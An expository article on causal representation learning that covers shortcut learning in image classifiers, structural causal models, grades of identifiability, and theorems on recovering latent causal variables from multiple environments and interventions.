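# Causal representation learning and robust generalization

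## What causal representation learning proposes

Causal representation learning is a line of machine learning research. It aims to build models that take in raw data, such as the pixels of an image, and recover the high-level quantities behind the data, such as an object's position or the strength of the light, along with how these quantities affect one another. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues gave its best-known statement in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021). They hoped such models would make predictions that stay accurate when conditions change and would be able to compute what an action would do. Most earlier work on causality started from variables that a human expert had already chosen and measured, while most work on neural networks left causality out.

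### Cows on the beach

The proposal responds to a known weakness of image classifiers, which often make more errors on images from unfamiliar places. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-recognition service. The service correctly labelled cows on an alpine pasture, but of two pictures of cows on a beach, it found no animal in one and only an unspecified "mammal" in the other. They then trained a classifier on images from camera traps, which are cameras fixed at one spot in the wild and triggered by motion or heat. After training on ten locations, the classifier got 19.06% of new images from those locations wrong, and 41.04% of images from nine other locations in the same region. Cropping the images to the animal lowered these error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. The rate at new locations was still more than double,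 so the background probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Such a classifier passes its tests because detecting grass is a successful strategy if most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, as *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains with the same example. Backgrounds carry a good deal of information. *Noise or Signal* (2020) reports that classifiers trained only on backgrounds sorted images into nine classes with about 40 to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing.

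Newer models still have this weakness. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell landbirds from waterbirds using image features from CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used models that match pictures with text. Every landbird in the training set appeared on land and every waterbird on water. On the combination of bird and background where it did worst, the classifier was 24.5% accurate with CLIP and 21.9% with SigLIP 2, well below the 50% expected from guessing. When Zaazou and Thomas trained the image models further on objects pasted onto many random backgrounds, these figures rose to 91.8% and 92.7%. This method uses no causal model, but it requires someone to know beforehand that the background will change.

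Changing a picture's background can sharply reduce a model's accuracy, but backgrounds may explain few of its errors on ordinary photographs. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) edited new backgrounds into pictures from 33 classes, which lowered CLIP's accuracy by 23.78 percentage points on average. Some classes saw hardly any loss, while others lost more than 50 points. On unedited pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection, they traced only 9.1% of CLIP's errors to the background and nearly half to confusion between look-alike categories. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) found on bird images that swapping the background can also change a model's confidence, which matters for any system that abstains when it is unsure.

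### A small causal model of a photograph

Take a made-up collection of photographs. Half show grass and half show sand. On grass there is a cow in nine pictures out of ten, on sand in one out of ten, and the light varies independently of both. Three equations describe how a scene comes about:

- Terrain: T := U_T
- Cow: C := 1 if U_C is below 0.9 (on grass) or below 0.1 (on sand), otherwise 0
- Light: L := U_L

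The U terms are independent noise. U_T determines whether the terrain is grass or sand, with equal odds, and U_C is a random number between 0 and 1. A *structural causal model* is a set of equations like this one, which gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and independent noise. Each equation is a *mechanism*. Terrain, cow and light are *causal variables*, which are high-level quantities that an action can change and that affect other quantities, even if only the picture. They are also *latent variables*, because the image file records only pixels.

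A classifier that predicts "cow" whenever it detects grass is right for 90% of these pictures. If grass becomes more common, its accuracy stays at 90%, because whether a cow appears still depends on the terrain in the same way. But if a farmer starts moving the herd to the beach every morning, so that cows stand on sand nine times in ten and on grass one time in ten, its accuracy drops to 10%. A classifier that responds to the animal itself stays as accurate as before.

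The farmer has performed an *intervention*, a change to one or more mechanisms. This intervention is soft because the presence of a cow still depends on the terrain, but in a different way. If he had put a cow in every scene regardless of the terrain (C := 1), the intervention would have been hard, because the presence of a cow would no longer depend on its causes. The inland farm and the seaside farm are two *environments*, conditions of data collection with their own distributions. Pictures from the seaside farm are *out-of-distribution* for a classifier trained on pictures from the inland farm.

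The equations contain causal information that the correlations lack. In the original collection, the presence of a cow raises the probability of grass from 50% to 90%, and the presence of grass raises the probability of a cow by the same amount. But laying turf over the sand would bring cows, while putting a cow on the sand would not grow grass. A purely statistical model cannot distinguish between these two actions.

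A *counterfactual* asks what would have happened in the same case if some variable had been different. Suppose a picture shows a cow on sand, and we ask whether the cow would have been there if the ground had been grass. On sand a cow appears only if U_C is below 0.1, and any such value also gives a cow on grass. The answer is therefore certainly yes, whereas the probability of a cow in grass scenes in general is 90%. Schölkopf and colleagues note that a causal graph with probabilities attached is enough to predict interventions but not to answer counterfactuals, which require holding the noise terms at their actual values.

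### From pixels to variables

In the farm example the variables came first and the picture second. Causal representation learning starts from the picture. In the setting of 2021, an observation X, say an image of d pixels, results from a nonlinear function G of a few causal variables:

X = G(S1, ..., Sn), with n much smaller than d.

G is the *mixing function*. A learning algorithm has X to work with and nothing else: no measurements of the variables, no knowledge of G, and usually no graph of what causes what. Schölkopf and colleagues do assume that the distribution of the variables splits into one factor for each, where PAi stands for the direct causes of Si:

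P(S1, ..., Sn) = P(S1 | PA1) × P(S2 | PA2) × ... × P(Sn | PAn).

For the farm this reads P(T) × P(C | T) × P(L), and each factor corresponds to one mechanism.

Moran and Aragam (2026) argue in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* that the pixels themselves cannot serve as the variables, because intervening on a single pixel is generally not meaningful and the background occupies different pixels in different images. A coordinate for "background" has to mean the same thing in every image before we can talk about changing it.

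Schölkopf and colleagues sketch a model in which an *encoder*, a learned function, compresses the image into n numbers, ideally the noise terms U. The structural equations turn those numbers into causal variables, and a *decoder* turns the variables back into an image. Training adjusts all three parts until the output resembles the input. Without the structural equations, the model is an ordinary *autoencoder*, an encoder and a decoder that learn together to reproduce data through a narrow bottleneck. If the equations are unknown, the decoder can learn to do their job as well as its own, but the causal graph is then only implicit in the decoder's weights.

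Reconstruction alone will not produce the right variables. An autoencoder that encodes each farm picture as three numbers could reproduce every picture even if each number mixed terrain, cow and light. When all the data come from one distribution, infinitely many such encodings fit equally well. The question of *identifiability* is which data and assumptions remove this ambiguity. Current methods therefore add a term to the training objective. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) writes the objective as the sum of a task term (reconstruct the image, or predict a hidden part of it) and a weighted constraint that favours causal structure, such as a penalty on the number of links between variables.

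An example from Schölkopf and colleagues shows what a constraint of this kind can exploit. Somebody moves a finger, and a cube falls as a result. The positions of both the finger and the cube change, but only one mechanism does, the one that sets the finger's position. The cube's equation stays the same and has a new input. In the image, however, many pixels change at once, and if the intervention had been on the camera angle or the lighting, perhaps all of them would have. Because the change is small only in the right variables, a training procedure can favour variables in which changes look small.

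### The argument for robustness

The argument that such a model should cope with new conditions starts from the principle of *independent causal mechanisms*. Under this principle, the process that generates the data consists of autonomous modules, so changing one leaves the others alone, and knowing one gives no information about the others. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate it with the altitude and average temperature of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, but altitude should affect temperature in nearly the same way in both. Only the mechanisms have to be independent, so the variables can still be strongly correlated, as altitude and temperature are.

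Modularity is partly built into the formalism. Moran and Aragam observe that the usual definition of an intervention already assumes it, since an intervention changes one equation and leaves the rest as they are. But whether a real system is modular at the chosen level of description is an empirical question. Schölkopf and colleagues think the assumption usually holds. One exception they give is an object seen from an accidental viewpoint, where the object and the viewing angle line up and produce an optical illusion.

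The next premise, the *sparse mechanism shift hypothesis*, is the empirical claim that a small change in the distribution usually alters only a few mechanisms. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, state that it is a hypothesis about causal systems, not a fact, and that it is hard to verify. Their formal version is weaker. It requires only that some but not all mechanisms change, so a system of ten variables would satisfy it with nine altered mechanisms.

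Whether changes are sparse also depends on how detailed the description is. Perry and colleagues imagine a scale from microscopic physics, where the laws never change, to a crude summary with so many unmeasured causes that everything changes together. They expect sparse changes somewhere in the middle. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) similarly distinguishes elementary actions, each of which changes at most one mechanism, from complex ones, which may change several. Moving a finger is plausibly elementary, but moving a hospital's diagnostic software to another country plausibly isn't, because the patients, scanners and record-keeping all differ. Models more typically fail after complex changes like this.

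If few mechanisms change, a model whose parts match the mechanisms needs to relearn only the parts that changed, whereas a model that divides the distribution up differently has to adjust throughout. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) calls this a main argument for the efficiency of causal modelling. In the farm example, if the share of grass rises from 50% to 80%, P(T) changes and P(C | T) does not. In the reversed factorization, P(C) × P(T | C), both factors need new estimates, because the probability of a cow goes from 50% to 74% and the probability of grass given a cow goes from 90% to about 97%. Perry and colleagues proved that, with two variables, a change to either causal mechanism alters both factors of the reversed factorization unless the effects cancel exactly.

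If the earlier premises hold and the model's parts match the world's, it follows almost by arithmetic that fewer parts need relearning. Experiments still have to show whether training can produce such a model, whether the model can then identify the changed part from a handful of new examples, and whether the reduction in relearning is large enough to notice. The argument also covers only changes to the mechanisms among the variables, not changes to G, which the encoder has to undo. If the wildlife cameras switch from white flash to infrared, G changes, and a perfect model of the animals is of little help unless the camera was among the variables from the start.

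The 2021 paper says only that a causal model "should" need fewer examples, and it lists compelling evidence of an advantage over non-causal representations among the tasks for future research. Some in the field have been more confident than the evidence warrants. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) describes the field's premise as the idea that a causal representation gives robustness and generalization "for free" to any model that uses it, and Moran and Aragam write that the benefits for transfer are "widely believed".

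### Aims and obstacles

Schölkopf and colleagues connected their proposal to existing problems in machine learning. One was *disentanglement*, the search for representations whose coordinates each capture a separate factor. Earlier methods mostly looked for statistically independent factors, which amounts to assuming, often wrongly, that no variable causes any other. Forks and knives, for example, tend to appear together, but a useful representation would still represent them separately because a person can remove one and leave the other.

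They also wanted mechanisms that a model could reuse across tasks, since data and computing power are limited for any single task. For example, a visual system that corrects for brightness once doesn't need a separate face recognizer for every light level. The most ambitious aim was a model of the world that supports intervention, planning and reasoning, which an agent could use to simulate an action before taking it. Accurate prediction is not enough for this, because a model can predict very well from variables that would not affect the outcome if someone changed them.

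One objection is that a huge network, trained on enough interventions, might learn all of this unaided. The paper raises this objection itself and grants that bigger models trained on bigger datasets often beat out-of-distribution benchmarks in the short term. It replies that nobody can test in advance whether the training data are diverse enough, so the error under an unseen shift may be arbitrarily large. It also argues that where causal assumptions are valid, a learner that ignores them should do worse than one that uses them. This second argument depends on how well the premises above hold.

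Proponents of causal representation learning acknowledged several obstacles. In many applications the causal variables are not given, and algorithms must infer them from low-level data. Researchers did not agree on which features of data reveal causal relations. The usual split into training and test sets might not show whether a model had found causal relations, so the field would need new benchmarks with recorded environments and interventions. Even for the limited cases that theory covered, researchers often lacked scalable and numerically sound algorithms. Fixed-length vectors also have no natural way to represent a scene in which the number of objects changes.

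Since then, purpose-built benchmarks have appeared and the theory has grown a great deal. But Moran and Aragam still describe interventions on unknown latent variables as a developing area, in which even the number of variables may be unknown. Li and colleagues find that the field is driven mainly by theory and pays much more attention to the causal constraint than to the training task that accompanies it. When they varied the task on CausalVerse, one of the newer benchmarks, how well the causal constraints worked depended strongly on the task.

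## What it means to recover a causal variable

Most of the theory concerns identifiability, which has a strict definition in statistics. Take a model with parameters θ, where each value of θ gives a distribution P_θ over the possible observations. The model is identifiable if two different values never give the same distribution:

P_θ1 = P_θ2 implies θ1 = θ2.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate identifiability with two coins. The first lands heads with probability θ. In the long run the share of heads equals θ, so the model is identifiable. The second "coin" is a computer program that draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A program with μ = 1 and σ = 1 reports heads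 84% of the time, and so does one with μ = 2 and σ = 2. Neither more tosses nor a better algorithm can distinguish the two programs, because the model gives them the same probability of heads.

For causal representation learning the strict definition asks too much. One model may measure an object's position in metres and another in feet, and if their mixing functions compensate for the difference, both produce the same images. The order of the coordinates is arbitrary too. Theorems therefore promise recovery up to a stated set of harmless changes. In the version of Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, an encoder f identifies the latent variables S, which the mixing function G turns into observations, up to a class of transformations if

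f(G(S)) = h(S) for some h in that class.

A larger class makes for a weaker result.

### Grades of recovery

Joshi and colleagues use an electrical circuit as their example. Four quantities influence the sensor readings: ambient temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V.

Under recovery up to *permutation and rescaling*, the encoder might return (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V), in any order. Changing one coordinate changes one quantity, and equal steps in the coordinate correspond to equal steps in the quantity. The encoder doesn't label the coordinates, so the user still has to find out which one is the temperature. One nonzero thermometer reading is then enough to convert that coordinate into degrees.

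*Elementwise nonlinear* recovery would allow (tanh T, R³, ∛I, sinh V). Each coordinate still depends on a single quantity and always rises or always falls with it. A user can therefore rank cases by temperature and test which quantities are independent of each other, which still gives evidence about the causal graph. But the original scale is lost. A step from 1 to 2 in R³ is a larger change in resistance than a step from 7 to 8, and a straight-line relation between two quantities may look curved. Von Kügelgen and colleagues concluded in 2024 that this makes it impossible to predict the exact outcome of an intervention. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, think this may be too strong, since a user can make exact predictions in the units of the learned coordinates.

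Under *affine* recovery, each coordinate is a weighted sum of all four quantities plus a constant. All the information is still there, and a linear regression on these coordinates predicts as well as one on the originals. A user with labels can also undo the mixing. For n variables, n + 1 noiseless labelled examples are generally enough to solve for the weights and constants. Without labels, a user has no way to change the temperature alone. A change to one mechanism also tends to show up in every coordinate, which defeats the purpose of looking for sparse changes. Affine recovery is neither stronger nor weaker than elementwise recovery, since affine recovery allows only linear mixing, while elementwise recovery allows each variable to be transformed nonlinearly but not mixed with the others.

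*Block-identifiability* separates groups of variables without separating the variables within each group. In wildlife photographs, one block might hold everything about the animal, such as its species, pose and size, and another everything about the background. A classifier could then use only the animal block, and an editor could swap backgrounds between pictures, but the editor couldn't change the animal's pose and be sure of keeping its size. Blocks would be enough for the cow on the beach, but computing the effect of changing one particular variable generally requires having that variable on its own, as in the first two grades.

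### Why one distribution is not enough

Even when data are linear mixtures of independent variables, they may not determine what those variables are. Suppose the variables are standard Gaussian. Rotating them does not change their joint distribution, so the data cannot determine which rotation is correct. *Independent component analysis* (ICA), a family of methods that look for statistically independent variables behind a mixture, avoids this problem by assuming that at most one of the variables is Gaussian. Sums of independent variables tend to be more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so an algorithm can search for the combinations of the data that are least Gaussian. In the linear case, this recovers the variables up to permutation and rescaling.

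Images are nonlinear mixtures of object positions and light levels, and the assumption no longer helps with such mixtures. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function can be anything. Later work usually cites their 1999 journal paper for this result.

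One way to construct false solutions goes back to Georges Darmois in 1952. If we replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height, the percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so they are independent of height. An algorithm that searches for independent components could return height and this percentile. It could equally return weight and the percentile of height among people of the same weight. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that, judged by independence alone, any observed variable could count as one of the hidden components.

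A second construction rotates each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. Let S1 and S2 be independent standard Gaussian variables. Their joint density is

p(s1, s2) = (1/2π) exp(−r²/2), where r² = s1² + s2².

Suppose we rotate each point (S1, S2) around the origin by 90 degrees times r, where r is its distance from the origin. The point (1, 0) moves to (0, 1), and (2, 0) moves to (−2, 0). The new variables are still two independent standard Gaussians, like S1 and S2, because the rotation preserves area and keeps each point on its own circle around the origin, where the density is constant. But each new variable mixes S1 and S2. If S1 rises from 1 to 2 while S2 stays at 0, the first new variable falls from 0 to −2 and the second from 1 to 0.

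If m denotes this twist, another model can have m(S) as its latent variables and a mixing function that undoes the twist and then applies G. This model produces the same images with the same frequencies as the true model, so even infinite data could not distinguish the two. Replacing 90 with any other number gives another solution. The same problem arises when the variables aren't Gaussian. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) points out that reshaping each variable separately can turn independent variables with well-behaved densities into Gaussians. One can then apply the twist and reverse the reshaping.

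Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, for any two or more independent latent variables with a density, infinitely many invertible transformations preserve the distribution while making every new variable depend on every old one.

Locatello and colleagues also tested disentanglement methods in practice. Most methods at the time were variants of the *variational autoencoder* (VAE), whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes and whose training pulls the codes towards a fixed distribution, usually independent standard Gaussians. They took six such variants, each with an extra term or schedule meant to separate the factors, and trained each at six strengths with 50 random seeds on seven image collections, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models had the same network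 architecture and number of coordinates (ten). The images were simple drawn shapes, rendered scenes, cars and toys. Three of the collections added colour, noise or patches of Munch's *The Scream* to the same set of shapes. They then used six scores, all of which require knowledge of the true factors, to measure how well each model had separated them.

On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed. Neither reconstruction error nor any other label-free measure consistently identified the good models, so a user without labels could not tell which they were. Settings that worked well on one data set helped little on another. Judged by the same score, they matched or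 beat a random choice in 59.3% of trials on a different data set, compared with 80.7% on the same one. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets and reached the same conclusions.

The seed would matter this much if the training objective did not determine which solution a network learns, though networks getting stuck in poor solutions may also contribute. The theorem covers arbitrary generative models. Locatello and colleagues grant that real data may have a structure that a suitable method could exploit, and they ask researchers to state which structure they are relying on. They also found no reliable sign that models with higher scores needed fewer labelled examples for a later task. This is weak evidence about what a properly disentangled model could do, because the methods did not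 reliably disentangle anything.

Moran and Aragam distinguish two ways to make causal variables recoverable, which are restricting the model and collecting richer data from several environments. Buchholz and colleagues took the first approach and proved that if the mixing function preserves angles locally, and at most one variable is Gaussian, then three or more independent variables can be recovered up to their order, their signs, a shift and a common scale. Requiring the mixing function to preserve volume instead is not enough. Such conditions on the mixing function are hard to check in practice because its inputs are unobserved.

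### How an auxiliary variable breaks the tie

The second way out needs data that differ in some recorded respect, such as which segment of a recording they come from. Suppose there are two segments. S1 has a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 3 in the second, while S2 has a standard deviation of 1 in both. The twist is still undetectable in the first segment. In the second, the points form an elongated cloud, which the twist winds into a spiral whose coordinates are not independent. A learner that requires independence within every segment can therefore reject the twisted solution. It can also reject a 45-degree rotation, which would tilt the elongated cloud and make its coordinates correlated.

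Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, built this idea into the *identifiable variational autoencoder*, or iVAE. Every observation comes with an auxiliary variable u, such as the number of a time segment or a class label. Where an ordinary VAE assumes one distribution for the latent variables z, the iVAE learns how that distribution depends on u, on the assumption that the latent variables are independent once u is known:

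p(z | u) = p(z1 | u) × p(z2 | u) × ... × p(zn | u).

Each factor belongs to an exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussians, and has k parameters that vary with u. The main theorem requires that different latent values never give the same noise-free observation, and that u takes at least nk + 1 values at which the parameters differ in sufficiently varied ways. For five Gaussian variables whose means and variances both change, u must take at least 11 values. Any two models that fit the data perfectly then agree up to a linear mixing of certain functions of the latent variables, which for these Gaussians are z and z². Under some further smoothness conditions, there is no mixing between different variables.

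How much a user can recover depends on what changes between the segments. If only the means of Gaussian variables change, the linear mixing remains and recovery reaches only the affine grade. If only the variances change, Hyvärinen and colleagues note that the guarantee may cover only the squares of the variables, so a user learns how far a variable is from zero but not its sign. This falls short even of the elementwise grade, which requires each coordinate to be an invertible function of its variable.

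Khemakhem and colleagues tested the method on artificial data. They used a neural network to mix five Gaussian variables, with 1,000 samples in each of 40 segments. The average correlation between the true variables and their best-matched learned coordinates was above 95%. An ordinary VAE and two disentanglement methods did far worse on the same data. The data satisfied the theorem's assumptions by construction, so the result shows that training can find the solution when one exists, but not how often real data meet the assumptions. Khemakhem and colleagues originally extended the theorem to discrete observations, but later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim.

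For causal purposes, the most restrictive assumption is that the latent variables are independent given u. If u records which farm a photograph comes from, terrain and cow are still strongly related within each farm, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. It could apply to the noise terms of a structural causal model if the environments differ only in the distributions of those terms, but it would not recover the model's equations. Theorems that use interventions allow the latent variables to cause one another.

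### Is there one true set of variables?

All of these results take for granted that there is a true set of latent variables to find. The circuit gives some reason for doubt. Two physical laws connect its four quantities:

R = R0 (1 + α(T − T0)) and V = IR,

where R0 is the resistance at a reference temperature T0 and α is a property of the material. That leaves two degrees of freedom. As long as some current flows, any pair of quantities except T and R determines the other two, so (T, I) and (T, V) are both complete descriptions of the circuit. Yet V depends on both T and I, so neither description is an elementwise version of the other. If (T, I) is the truth, an encoder that returns (T, V) has entangled the variables, and if (T, V) is the truth, it has recovered them perfectly.

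A method that looks for independent variables could choose one set, but its choice would depend on the power supply. If the supply fixes the current, the current can vary independently of the temperature, and the two determine the voltage. If it fixes the voltage, current and voltage switch roles. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level of description depends on the later task and that nobody can determine it from the representation.

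Jørgensen and colleagues raise a more basic objection through an invented dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B and predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, the distribution of A will not change. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5 and finds that A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries other actions until one leaves A's distribution unchanged, and she takes this as confirmation. Because she attributes any change in A's distribution to an intervention on A, no experiment could count against her belief.

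The paper turns this into a theorem. If an action counts as a given intervention exactly when it produces the distribution that the model predicts for that intervention, then every causal model that fits the passive data is correct about all its interventions. Worse, four requirements that each sound reasonable lead to this circular rule:

- An action that has the same result as an intervention in the model counts as that intervention.
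- No action counts as two interventions with different results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the model includes.
- An action that creates dependencies which the causal graph rules out does not count as an intervention.

A testable model requires giving up at least one of these, for example by letting actions count only as hard interventions. On this view, a model has causal meaning only once someone has specified which real actions correspond to which of its interventions.

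In their stylized cholesterol example, LDL and HDL levels vary independently across a population, and a heart disease score equals twice the LDL level minus the HDL level, plus noise. A model that contains only total cholesterol and the score fits the observational data with a slope of one half. But raising total cholesterol by one unit through LDL raises the score by 2, while raising it by one unit through HDL lowers the score by 1. The effect of raising total cholesterol is therefore undefined until we specify how much of the change comes from each.

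Jørgensen and colleagues show that recovery up to permutation and elementwise change preserves correct interventional predictions if every possible action behaves like an intervention on a single variable. Training data usually cover only some of the possible actions, so this identifiability guarantee depends on an assumption about the actions missing from the data.

Schölkopf and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the appropriate granularity of causal variables depends on the tasks of interest and on the data, including which interventions are possible. An engineer whose power supply fixes the current should model temperature and current. A doctor who has one drug for LDL and another for HDL needs both variables. An insurer who only wants to predict heart disease in an unchanged population could use total cholesterol alone.

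The reply seems right, but it means the theorems can guarantee only that if certain variables generated the data, a learner will recover them up to some grade. Those may not be the variables a user needs, and a representation meant for general use has to support actions that nobody has listed yet. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest reversing the order of work, so that researchers first state how actions correspond to interventions and then search for a representation whose predictions about those actions hold. Researchers must also require the representation to keep the information the task needs, because a representation that maps every image to 0 makes no false predictions.

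## Proofs that use interventions and multiple environments

The iVAE theorem requires latent variables that are independent within each environment, so it doesn't cover terrain and cows, which are dependent. From 2022 on, several groups proved that interventions can make latent variables recoverable even when those variables cause one another. The data usually come from one *observational* environment, where nobody intervenes, and several others, each with an intervention that changes the mechanism of a single variable. The learner receives the images or measurements from each environment but not the values of the latent variables. In most of these results, a picture from one environment also has no matching picture in another.

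### A worked example with two variables

An intervention on one variable replaces one factor of the joint density and leaves the others alone. Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2023), in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions*, built a method on this fact for linear mixing, which Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, extended to nonlinear mixing. The logarithm of the density is a sum with one term for each variable:

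log p(z) = log p(z1 | pa1) + ... + log p(zn | pan).

The *score function* is the gradient of this sum, a list of its slopes in the direction of each variable. Suppose an intervention on variable i replaces p(zi | pai) with q(zi | pai). If we subtract the new score function from the old one, all the other terms cancel:

difference = gradient of [log p(zi | pai) − log q(zi | pai)].

The bracket contains only zi and its direct causes, so the difference can be nonzero only in their coordinates.

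Now take two latent variables and two sensors, where U1 and U2 are independent standard Gaussian noise:

- Z1 := U1
- Z2 := Z1 + U2
- X1 = Z1 + Z2
- X2 = 2Z1 + 3Z2

In environment A, a hard intervention raises the variance of Z1 from 1 to 4. In environment B, a hard intervention makes Z2 a standard Gaussian that is independent of Z1. Subtracting each environment's score function from the observational one gives:

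- A: (−¾z1, 0)
- B: (z2 − z1, z1)

The learner cannot calculate these differences because it has no access to Z, but it can estimate the score functions of X. With linear mixing, the difference in Z equals the transposed mixing matrix times the difference in X. Solving for the differences in X gives:

- A: −¾z1 × (3, −1)
- B: (z2 − z1) × (3, −1) + z1 × (−2, 1)

In A, the difference lies along the direction (3, −1) at every data point. In B, the differences spread over the whole plane. If there were no arrow between the variables, the differences in B would also lie along a single line. The learner can therefore conclude that the variable that changed in A causes the variable that changed in B. The direction (3, −1) also gives the first variable, since 3X1 − X2 = Z1.

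Identifying the second variable takes one more step, because replacing Z2 with Z2 + cZ1, for almost any number c, leaves the pattern of lines and planes unchanged. But the intervention in B was hard, so Z1 and Z2 are independent there, and only c = 0 makes the combination uncorrelated with Z1. This leaves X2 − 2X1 = Z2, up to scale. If the intervention had been soft, say Z2 := ½Z1 + U2, the learner could not have used this independence to determine c.

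With n variables, the differences from all n interventions span n dimensions. Leaving out one environment reduces this to n − 1 only if the variable intervened on in that environment has no effect on the others. The algorithm of Varici and colleagues finds such a variable, sets its environment aside and repeats until all the variables are in causal order.

Nonlinear mixing bends the lines, but the approach still works because the mixing function is the same in every environment. The function stretches and squeezes space, which changes the density at each point by the same factor in every environment, so the ratio of two environments' densities is the same for an image as for the latent values behind it. In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) identify the logarithm of this ratio as the common object underlying many proofs in nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning.

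The same ratios imply that if somebody performs the interventions of A and B together, the new density is the density in A times the density in B, divided by the observational density. This holds for the sensor readings too, so a learner can predict unseen combinations of such interventions without recovering any causal variable, as Varici and colleagues point out.

### The main theorems

*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) considers linear causal equations and linear mixing. It proves that observational data and one hard intervention on each variable are enough to recover the variables up to order and scale, together with the causal graph and the target of each intervention. The proof compares inverse covariance matrices with and without an intervention, which differ by a matrix of rank 1 if the intervened variable has no causes in the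 graph and by a matrix of rank 2 otherwise.

They also proved that in the worst case every variable needs an intervention. In the example above, suppose we have no data from environment B. A learner could then take Z1 and the noise U2 as the latent variables, with X1 = 2Z1 + U2 and X2 = 5Z1 + 3U2. Z1 and U2 are independent in both remaining environments, so a model with no arrow between them fits the data perfectly.

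With soft interventions, Squires and colleagues could guarantee recovering only the *ancestor* relations, that is, whether one variable affects another, directly or through others. For example, suppose Z1 affects Z2, and Z3 equals Z2 plus noise. If we can replace Z2 with Z2 + Z1 and still fit the data, then Z3 equals the new variable minus Z1, plus noise. The new model therefore has a direct arrow from Z1 to Z3 that the true model lacks.

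A different kind of proof starts from the *support*, the set of values that the variables can take. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, assume that the mixing function and the learned decoder are polynomials of the same degree. In their simplest case, there is one latent variable z and both polynomials are quadratic. They have to produce the same measurements, so the learned variable and its square can each be at most quadratic in z. If the learned variable were quadratic in z, its square would have degree four, so it must be linear. With more variables, the same reasoning shows that the learned representation recovers the latent variables up to an affine transformation.

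They then add data from a *do-intervention*, a hard intervention that sets a variable to a constant. The learner must find a coordinate that is constant throughout these data. By the first step, this coordinate is a weighted sum of all the variables. The other variables still vary freely, so their weights must be zero, and the coordinate equals the target variable up to shift and scale. The proof does not use the causal relations between the variables, so it also works if the researcher selects observational images with one background colour. When a hard intervention leaves its target random, Ahuja and colleagues guarantee only that each learned coordinate mixes a limited group of variables.

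In *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) allowed any smooth, invertible mixing function, such as an idealized image renderer, but assumed linear causal equations with Gaussian noise. The log-density ratio between an interventional and the observational environment is then a quadratic function of the latent variables, even though it may be a complicated function of the pixels. This quadratic form restricts the possible solutions to linear mixtures of the true variables. The argument of Squires and colleagues then applies, and one hard intervention per variable is again enough.

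*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) drops the restrictions on both the causal model and the mixing function by using two different hard interventions on each variable. Both interventions cut the variable off from its causes, and all other mechanisms are the same in the two environments, so the ratio of the two densities depends on that variable alone. In any other model that fits the data, the same ratio must depend on only one coordinate. If the ratio always rises or always falls with the variable, as the theorem requires, the variable must be a function of that coordinate. This gives elementwise nonlinear recovery, the best possible grade for interventional data without further assumptions.

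This argument works only if the learner knows which environments share a target. Varici and colleagues removed this requirement for cases where observational data are also available. They also dropped the assumption of *faithfulness*, which rules out causal influences that cancel exactly. Their algorithm considers encoder-decoder pairs that reproduce the data and searches for the pair whose score differences have the fewest nonzero coordinates. For two variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues needed only one hard intervention on each, provided the mechanisms are not finely tuned to one another. In a small test with three variables, one intervention on each also gave approximate recovery when they supplied the causal order.

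Elementwise recovery loses the scale of the variables, but von Kügelgen and colleagues showed that it preserves the strength of each causal arrow. They measure strength by how much the joint distribution changes when one cuts the arrow and gives the affected variable an independent copy of its cause. A scientist could use this measure to check whether a causal link has weakened between two experiments.

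Brehmer, de Haan, Lippe and Cohen (2022) used paired data, which show the same case before and after a hard intervention on one variable. The pairs are counterfactual because both observations share the values of everything the intervention did not affect. According to the summary by Ahuja and colleagues, such data give elementwise recovery for any smooth, invertible mixing function, provided that each causal mechanism is an invertible function of its noise. The guarantee is strong, but the data are hard to get. For example, a laboratory that has to destroy a cell to measure it cannot measure the same cell again after an intervention.

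Except for the two-intervention theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues, all the results in this table also use data without an intervention.

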